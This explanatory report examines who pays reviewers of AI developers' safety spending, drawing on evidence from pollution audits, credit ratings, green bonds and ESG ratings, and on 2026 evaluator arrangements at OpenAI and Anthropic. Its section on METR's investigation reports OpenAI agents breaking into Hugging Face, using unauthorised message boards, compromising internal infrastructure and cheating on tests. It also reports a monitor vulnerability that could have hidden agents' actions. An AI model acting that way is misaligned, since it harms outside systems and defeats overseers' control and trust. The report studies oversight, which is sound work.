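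- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the more accurate half 52,500.

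Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants audited under the usual system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the re-checks found 59% above it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion.

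| Result | Usual system | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checks of particulates at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average gap between audit and re-check (standard deviations) | −0.30 | −0.09 |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many particulate readings just under the limit. When an audit firm worked under both systems at once, it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the reform than at one under the usual system. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

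About six months after the last audit visits, pollution at the plants under the reform was also lower, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. The dirtiest plants made the cuts, so the share of readings within the limit barely moved. They had the most to fear from an accurate report. Plants at more than ten times the limit faced a closure warning or lost their power or water in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for plants that exceeded it by a factor of less than 1.5. The average depends partly on a few extreme readings at plants under the usual system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

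The experiment cannot show whether auditors tell the truth just because the audited company stops paying them. Plants under the reform got all of its changes at once, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. With central payment alone, plants could have kept choosing lenient auditors. If the researchers had assigned auditors at random but kept the old price, the auditors still could not have afforded to take the measurements. Without re-checks, auditors might have kept the higher fee without taking the measurements.

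Some evidence exists on the individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution at plants under the reform jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably made auditors more accurate. However, the bonus began at the same time for all of these plants, so another change that season could explain the jump. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative signs that a recent re-check made auditors more accurate at plants under the usual system. No comparable evidence isolates the effect of central payment.

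An AI developer would choose and pay its reviewer, as plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. But the 29% rate of false reports should not be applied to AI, because the Gujarat market had many small firms competing on price to supply a document that plants needed by law. A large accounting firm has more to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that a few big firms have better incentives than many small ones, but add that recent American experience shows that having a few big firms is not enough without oversight. They also mention some evidence that, even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

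Re-checks of safety spending would be harder to arrange. An engineer can take another sample from the same pipe ten days later, but a second reviewer checking whether a project was alignment research would have to read much of the same evidence as the first, including the developer's own descriptions.

### When S&P began to charge borrowers

Credit ratings provide a better test of the effect of payment alone. Rating agencies grade bonds from AAA, the safest, down to D, for default. They originally sold these grades to investors, but cheap photocopying let investors share them and hurt sales, so the agencies began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in July 1974. For the four years in between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

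*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging bond issuers, Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the borrower's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved it $51,000 a year in 1974 money. A general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain the change, because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout.

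According to Jiang and colleagues, S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees, where the agency had more to earn, or lower credit quality, where the borrower had more to gain. A conflict of interest would produce this pattern.

However, a higher rating is not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switches and found that when agencies that charged borrowers were more optimistic than those that charged investors, the companies they rated went on to earn higher profits. After the change, the agencies that charged borrowers also became better and faster at predicting default, relative to the others. The proposed explanation is that borrowers share private information with agencies they hire, which would mean that S&P had previously been too harsh because it lacked this information.

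Both findings may be partly right. An agency could learn more from a paying client and also treat that client a little too leniently. Better information is especially important for AI, because a reviewer cannot see the payroll or the computing logs without the developer's cooperation. But the developer could grant that access without choosing or paying the reviewer, so this benefit is a reason for cooperation more than for the fee.

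The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends issuer payment on other grounds, arguing that it gives markets a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even in the mortgage markets that the 2008 financial crisis disrupted, securities with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This is evidence that the agencies ranked securities in roughly the right order, but they could still have rated nearly all of them too generously. To check whether a developer kept a promise to spend 20% of its compute on safety, a reader needs an accurate figure, not just a correct ranking of developers.

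### Why competition may not help

If a developer's chosen reviewer is too lenient, an obvious remedy is to have more reviewers compete on quality. Becker and Milbourn tested this idea by studying the growth of the rating agency Fitch, which became a serious third competitor to Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so the researchers could check whether Moody's and S&P changed their ratings more where they faced more competition.

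Ratings shifted in the borrowers' favour as Fitch's market share grew. A rise of 14 percentage points in that share was associated with a rating one step higher for about one company in five, or one in nine when the researchers followed the same companies over time. The ratings also became much less useful for separating risky companies from safe ones. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer "investment grade", compared with only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share.

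Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason is reputation. Competition reduces the profits an agency can expect from a good name, so the agency has less reason to protect it. In the simple model above, this makes the loss if detected smaller. Feedback in this market is also slow, since an agency may first rate a bond 10 or even 20 years before it matures.

Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else might have raised both its share and the ratings. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch grew faster where demand for ratings or company profits were rising. The bonds Fitch rated also tended to have lower ratings from its rivals, so it was not simply picking the best ones. These checks make the result more credible but do not prove that competition caused the decline.

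Other studies are less discouraging. Becker and Milbourn cite work by Covitz and Harrison on the years 1997 to 2002, which suggests that reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P. They also cite research finding that the arrival of a second agency improved the ratings of insurance companies. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business. Perhaps a second reviewer makes the first more careful, while further entrants mostly give clients more choice, but too few markets have been studied to be sure.

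In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, published ratings can be too favourable even though every agency is unbiased, because borrowers can look at several ratings and disclose only the best. Agencies nearly agree about simple assets, so borrowers gain little by shopping around. Ratings of complex assets vary more, which makes the published ones too favourable on average, and more agencies make this bias worse. The model also offers one possible explanation for why ratings paid for by borrowers showed no obvious upward bias from the 1970s until complicated mortgage securities became common.

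*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models rating agencies that can themselves inflate ratings. In the model, an agency is more likely to do this when more investors take ratings at face value, or when it expects less damage to its reputation. Both conditions are more common in booms. Two competing agencies can also leave investors worse off than a single agency with the same rating policy, because issuers can shop for favorable ratings.

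Shopping probably had little to do with Becker and Milbourn's result. Moody's and S&P rate essentially all corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the borrower pays, so a company cannot suppress a rating it dislikes. The agencies can rate these bonds without the borrower's help because listed companies publish detailed accounts. Issuers of mortgage securities could avoid a rating by withholding the information the agencies needed. An AI developer is more like the mortgage issuers, because nobody can give an opinion on its safety spending without seeing its internal records.

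The models also suggest that some safety-spending claims are more exposed to opinion shopping than others. Reviewers should nearly agree on how many chip-hours a named team used, but they may differ widely on how much post-training counts as safety work. A developer would therefore gain much more from seeking a sympathetic reviewer on the second question.

Charging readers instead of the reviewed company has its own problems. Skreta and Veldkamp find that investor-initiated ratings reduce the bias but could cause the market for information to collapse. Investors who pay may also want a particular answer. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes preliminary evidence that ratings lean towards paying clients' positions, though less so when the rated company has more sophisticated investors. A campaign group that paid for a review of a developer's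 safety budget might likewise want it to find that the developer had exaggerated.

### Second-party opinions on green bonds

Green bond reviewers do work that is closer to a review of safety spending, because informed people can disagree about whether a planned use of money deserves a label. But the evidence on payment is thinnest for these reviewers. No study appears to have measured whether borrowers' fees make second-party opinions more favourable. To measure this, researchers would need reviewers who judged the same bonds without taking the borrower's money, as S&P did before 1974, and the green bond market has few.

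Reviewers can defend being paid by the borrower much as rating agencies do. The borrower has the unpublished details of the plan, it can pay once for an opinion that every investor then reads free, and a fee that is the same whatever the outcome does not directly reward a favourable opinion. The last point is fair for a single job, but such a fee does less to remove the pressure on a reviewer that hopes to be hired to review the borrower's next bond.

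The main complaint is about that pressure, and legislators have taken it seriously. The EU requires users of its green bond label to hire registered reviewers, partly because of the risk of conflicts of interest. The worry about incentives is well founded, but it doesn't measure how biased the reviewers' opinions are.

Counting favourable opinions would not show whether payment affects them. If a reviewer objects to a draft plan, the borrower may drop a doubtful project and deserve the favourable opinion it then receives. Or the borrower may drop the reviewer and find another who accepts the project. Investors see a favourable opinion in both cases. To distinguish them, a researcher would need the earlier drafts and the names of all the reviewers the borrower had approached.

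Hunt found that US companies with an early review later gave less detail about their projects. This does not show whether payment affects a reviewer's opinion, because the borrowing company, not the reviewer, decides how much detail to publish.

A lenient green bond reviewer also runs little risk of exposure, because no default draws attention when a borrower ignores its plan. But anyone suspicious can at least visit the site and see whether the wind farm exists. A lenient reviewer of AI safety spending would be even harder to catch, because a misclassified research project looks much like a correctly classified one, and the people who could tell them apart mostly work for the developer. If the chance of exposure were 1%, a reviewer would need more than 100 clients of equal value before fear of losing them was enough to keep it honest, and there are far fewer than 100 leading AI developers.

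## Who pays AI safety reviewers in 2026

Some outside reviewers of AI developers have tried to avoid conflicts of interest by refusing the developers' money. They mostly study how models behave and whether safeguards work, rather than what developers spend. A reviewer of safety spending would face many of the same difficulties, because the same few companies would decide who could see their records and what the reviewer could publish.

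### Donations, fees and free computing

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), one of the most prominent reviewers, is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It is funded mainly by donations and reports that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its donors include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, so it does not urgently need developers' fees.

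METR has tightened its rules on donors. Its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company. Many of these employees own shares in the companies METR assesses, so the old rule allowed people with a stake in the results to pay for much of the work.

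Developers still give METR free use of their models, which it needs for testing and research. Barnes listed this among METR's conflicting incentives.

Donors may have preferences too. Someone who gives money because they fear losing control of AI may find an alarming report more satisfying than a reassuring one. METR has many donors and could probably afford to lose one, but its public list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell how much it depends on any single donor. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) also applies METR's confidentiality levels, which range from public to restricted within METR itself, to information about funding and relationships with developers, so outsiders can't assume they see all of it.

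Other evaluators work for developers more directly. On its *Support us* page, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, one developer reported that it had sometimes paid private consultants to evaluate its models. It said that payment did not depend on their findings, but the developer could still choose whom to hire next time.

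### Business ties and job moves

A reviewer can have a financial interest in a developer without charging it for a review. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, agreed in November 2026 to place researchers inside OpenAI. Anthropic had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, and in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI executive proposed buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which cites The Information. The proposed price was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. The talks failed because Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

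Anthropic's $1 million is too small to give it much interest in how Goodfire judges a competitor. The possible sale to OpenAI is more concerning, because Goodfire's owners might want to reopen the talks. They also want AI developers as customers, so they have a commercial reason to keep OpenAI satisfied.

According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the consulting firm Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic when Anthropic chose it as a reviewer. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that reviewers working inside a developer should have no other significant commercial business with it. Accenture would not meet that condition if the joint group brings in significant revenue. Accenture may also care less about any fee for the review than about the joint business it could lose by upsetting Anthropic.

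People also move between developers and reviewers. Miles Brundage, who led the proposal for AI Assurance Levels, ran OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams before he started AVERI, a research institute that promotes outside audits, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A former employee knows where a company keeps its records and which claims to doubt, but may also feel loyalty or resentment towards it. Former employees may also own shares in the company, which Brundage and his co-authors acknowledged makes independent specialists harder to find. A reviewer can require staff to sell their shares or keep shareholders off reviews of that company. Friendships are harder to regulate, so a reviewer should at least disclose where its staff used to work.

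### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an AI safety non-profit. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, took part as a contractor to METR. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models, mainly to analyse the evidence.

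METR could probably have paid for the credits, which equal about 0.6% of the commitments it reported that August, but it also needed OpenAI's cooperation. The investigators needed private records of the agents' actions and reasoning, conversations with OpenAI's researchers, and a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model without the usual filters on hacking-related work. OpenAI also raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The company could have refused any of these requests, whoever paid for the investigation.

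OpenAI set the period for review, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May, or their compromise of more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for one of the seven, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The two sides also agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

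A narrow scope makes sense for such a short visit, and the seventh question was worth asking because many of the test's tasks turned out to be impossible, which pushed agents to cheat. But a reader would learn little from the answers about whether OpenAI had managed the incident well.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they had already seen. To test whether the set was complete, they drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

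A spending reviewer could use the same method by drawing computing jobs at random from the scheduler logs and looking for each one in the developer's ledger. The test would be only as reliable as the logs, which the reviewer might have to get from the developer, just as Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI for the message-board data.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. On the first page, the investigators assured readers that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. This assurance is useful because readers can't inspect the deleted material.

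In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies. They knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their main conclusions, but outsiders cannot tell how much the report would have changed without this concern. A reviewer funded by donations may not be invited to investigate again if it displeases a developer, so refusing fees removes only part of the pressure to please.

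METR and Redwood accepted tighter terms for a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system that ran from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions. The summary still described several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

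METR needs less cooperation to assess models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek and Qwen models. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of these models that METR carried out with no company involvement. A spending reviewer can't work this way, because payroll records and computing logs are held only by the company and its suppliers.

### The pledges of September 2026

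Public alarm about the summer's incidents led developers to promise outsiders more access. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company and said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same and promised evaluators "employee-like access". People in the industry call these reviewers embedded evaluators.

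On 29 September the White House announced a voluntary accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody had settled how to fund these reviewers, how much access they would have or whom they would report to. A company could therefore choose and pay its own reviewer and still plausibly claim to have honoured the accord.

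According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic chose Accenture as its first reviewer and will pay it directly. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the review. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own funds.

Tom's Guide reports that, as part of the partnership, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. If Anthropic spread $1 billion evenly, it would spend $200 million a year, at most about 1.7% of its annual rate of spending on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That may well be less than Anthropic already spends on safety. "Expect to invest" is weaker than a promise, and it is unclear whether Anthropic would count its payments to Accenture towards the total. Accenture would be a poor choice to check Anthropic's figure because it made the same claim about its own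 spending.

Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* was the first article to report the negotiations. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One of the sources said the parties had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position towards some evaluators.

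Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

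Anthropic has some reason to treat new firms differently while building trust, since they may not know which technical details would help a competitor. But a right to approve the whole report goes much further than protecting secrets requires. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, it will both pay for the review and be able to block an unfavourable report.

On 16 October, Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions to a second arrangement at Anthropic, which would give six METR researchers the same access as employees. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs also welcomed the access but thought six people could not audit a leading AI company, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents.

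### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*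 quotes a passage in which people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but had not said what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI had really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. He called the stated reasons a pretext, according to KJZZ's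 *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang warned that employees who worked closely with outside groups might now expect to be dismissed next.

Outsiders have too little evidence to decide who is right. OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private, which protects employees but means nobody can test its claim of a further breach. The company could have a good case. If it gives outsiders access to valuable secrets, it needs its staff to follow the rules on what they may share, and a sincere critic can still break those rules. But Korbak's work required frequent contact with METR, and an employer that objects to how somebody did that work should be able to give an example.

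The dismissals may make reviews harder even if OpenAI was justified. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so the cautious ones will say less. This would matter a lot in a spending review, because payroll might show that a researcher belongs to the safety team when only she or a colleague can say that she has spent the past six months on a product.

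Korbak and Balesni also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR. It did not, and it included METR among the assessors it announced the following month.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers. Transluce studies AI systems' behaviour and will examine OpenAI's own safety tests. OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

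thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the deletions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

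These terms protect Apollo against a developer that wants to suppress findings only because they are unfavorable, but similar terms would cause a problem in a spending review. For example, employees might tell a reviewer that managers had repeatedly refused the safety team's requests for compute. The reviewer could report this only if the developer confirmed it or had kept records of the refusals, which would give an advantage to developers that keep poor records.

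Critics argued that OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) adds that OpenAI limits Apollo to agreed models, periods and questions, and may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

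OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A pilot is a reasonable way to begin, but needing permission to speak to other employees falls short of the employee-like access Altman had promised.

The table compares the main engagements of 2026, using accounts by Wijk and colleagues, CNA, Tom's Guide, Reuters and thezvi, and METR's policy on payment.

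| Reviewer and developer | Who pays | Access | Right to publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | No payment from OpenAI; free credits | Transcripts, message-board data, nine researchers | Public report; OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitoring pilot | METR takes no fee; Redwood's terms unclear | Internal code, documents, some technical staff | Broad summary; reviewers could not disclose redactions |
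| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's; details unsettled in October | Unsettled in October |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Employee-level, for six people | Set by the evaluator, according to Anthropic |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear | Agreed models and records; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may redact evidence |
| METR at OpenAI, from November | METR's donors | Records and saved versions of a model from one large training run | Unclear |
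| Transluce at OpenAI | Unclear | Selected models, safety tests and results | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Models' internal activity during training | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Payment alone does not determine how much access a reviewer gets. METR takes no fee from Anthropic or OpenAI, yet it has an employee's access at Anthropic and a much narrower assignment at OpenAI. The difference seems to depend on what each developer was willing to allow.

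### Whether these reviews cover spending

None of METR's seven questions about the Hugging Face attack concerned money, staff numbers or the share of compute that OpenAI gives to safety. The four assessments OpenAI announced in November do not appear to cover these either. thezvi criticises them more broadly because none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such a check would include OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027, several months before the promise expires, but it will examine safety tests and how their results affect decisions to release models.

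Even an employee's access might not be enough for a spending review. An ordinary researcher at an AI company can probably see many computing jobs and project documents, but not her colleagues' salaries, the cloud contracts or the accounts the finance department uses to calculate total R&D spending. A spending reviewer would also need access to those records, but would have less use for unreleased models.

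Krell's objection that six people are too few is also weaker for spending. A team that reads everything a developer produces will soon fall behind, but spending can be checked by sampling entries from a ledger. If 5% of entries are wrong, a random sample of 59 is about as likely to include a wrong one whether the ledger has 2,000 entries or 200,000. Six people could examine 59 projects in a few weeks if the developer gave them the complete ledger and let them choose the sample.

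## Why rating providers disagree

Two reviewers could sample the same 59 projects from a developer's ledger, take no money from the developer, and still report different shares of spending on safety. Investors see the same problem in environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which score companies on matters such as pollution, working conditions and board independence. Investors usually pay for these ratings, so the ratings show how much providers disagree when the rated company isn't the customer. Most of the evidence is about ordinary companies rather than AI developers.

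### Six ratings of the same companies

In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared the ratings that six providers gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The providers were KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. Correlations between pairs of providers averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 across the 15 pairs, where 1 means that scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no relationship. Agreement was weakest on governance, where the average correlation was 0.30.

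A company that Sustainalytics placed in its top tenth could score below average with another provider. Providers disagreed even on some facts that anyone can look up. Their scores for whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board had a correlation of only 0.59. On lobbying, the correlation between Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG was negative, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

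Credit ratings agree far more closely than ESG ratings do. Berg and colleagues put the correlation between credit ratings at 0.99, using older data and converting the letter grades to numbers. *Peer Groups Matter* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal comparison in which one ESG rating explained 13% of the variation in another, compared with 82% for credit ratings. The two calculations differ, but both show a large gap.

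Berg and colleagues point to the subject matter as the reason for this gap. A credit rating estimates the chance of default, which everyone defines roughly the same way, and the agencies work from accounts that follow mature standards. ESG providers have to decide what good conduct means and then collect evidence that companies report in many different ways. Payment does not explain the gap, since credit agencies also charge the companies they rate, yet their ratings still agree.

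Adding up a project's cost is ordinary accounting, but deciding whether the project is safety work is closer to an ESG judgement.

### How the disagreement divides

To find out why the ratings differed, Berg and colleagues collected all 709 indicators that the six providers used and sorted them into 64 categories, such as water, corruption and product safety. They averaged each provider's indicators within a category to get a category score. They then estimated how much weight each provider gave each category by finding the weights that best reproduced its published ratings:

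rating ≈ sum of (weight × category score)

This simple formula accounted for 79 to 99% of the variation in the ratings, depending on the provider. With it, the researchers could split the gap between any two providers' ratings of a company into three parts:

- **Scope** is the part that comes from categories only one of the two providers covers.
- **Measurement** is the gap that remains on shared categories when both providers' scores get the same weights.
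- **Weight** is the rest, which arises because the providers weight the shared categories differently.

They then calculated how much each part contributed to the variation in the gap across all 924 companies:

contribution = covariance of the part with the gap / variance of the gap

The three contributions add up to 100%. One of them can be negative if it tends to offset the others.

| Pair of providers | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
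| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| Moody's ESG and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| S&P Global and MSCI | 59% | 52% | −10% |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |

The first row is a useful check on the method. MSCI owned KLD by 2014, and the two ratings probably drew on much the same data but covered different topics, so scope should be the main source of their disagreement.

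The small role of weights is the most secure result. Measurement's lead over scope is less certain because it depends on how broad the categories are. If the researchers had counted only identical indicators as shared, there would have been no overlap, and scope would have explained everything. When they used a broader set of 26 categories from a standards body, measurement's contribution rose to 60%. Under an alternative statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement. The researchers also gave a company a score of zero wherever a provider had no data on it, which assumes that missing data means poor performance.

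### The rater effect

Berg and colleagues also found that a provider that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in others, which they call a rater effect. Company identity alone explained 22% of the variation in category scores, and adding the combination of company and provider raised this to 38%. The increase was about as large, at 15 percentage points, after the researchers allowed for companies being better in some categories than others.

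One possible cause is that providers assign analysts to companies rather than to topics, so an analyst's general opinion of a company affects every score it gets. Another, which emerged from the researchers' conversations with S&P Global, is that some providers won't give a good score on an indicator if the company left the matching question blank, whatever the company does in practice. A company that ignores questionnaires would then score badly on every such indicator.

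A reviewer of safety spending could have the same bias. If she thinks a developer takes safety seriously, she may count every borderline project in the sample as safety work. Those errors would all raise her estimate of the safety share, and a larger sample would not cancel them out.

### Peer groups and disclosure

Most ESG providers grade companies against others in the same industry, and Kim and colleagues argue that earlier research overlooked how much the choice of peers matters. A cigarette maker may look average among other cigarette makers but very bad among food companies. Refinitiv, for example, classed British American Tobacco as a food and beverage company, while MSCI and S&P both classed it as a tobacco company. S&P compared it with far fewer companies than MSCI did.

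In a simulation using indicators that Refinitiv and S&P both report, peer groups and industry labels produced about 30% of the disagreement over whole industries when the underlying measurements nearly matched. When the measurements differed a lot, peer groups still mattered about half as much as measurement. Disagreement over industries also rose after official revisions to a widely used industry classification, which supports the peer-group explanation. But the revisions barely affected disagreement over individual companies, so peer groups add to Berg and colleagues' account without replacing it.

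The choice of comparison group could matter for AI developers, because there are few of them and they differ a lot. A developer that spends 11% of its R&D budget on safety would look generous in a group whose other members spend 3%, but stingy if the provider also compared it with a start-up founded to do safety research.

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that greater ESG disclosure led rating providers to disagree more, not less. This held both when they followed the same companies over time and when they studied companies that new rules had forced to disclose. Providers that have little information may fall back on similar assumptions, whereas a long report gives each of them more to interpret. The researchers also found more disagreement about outcomes than about policies.

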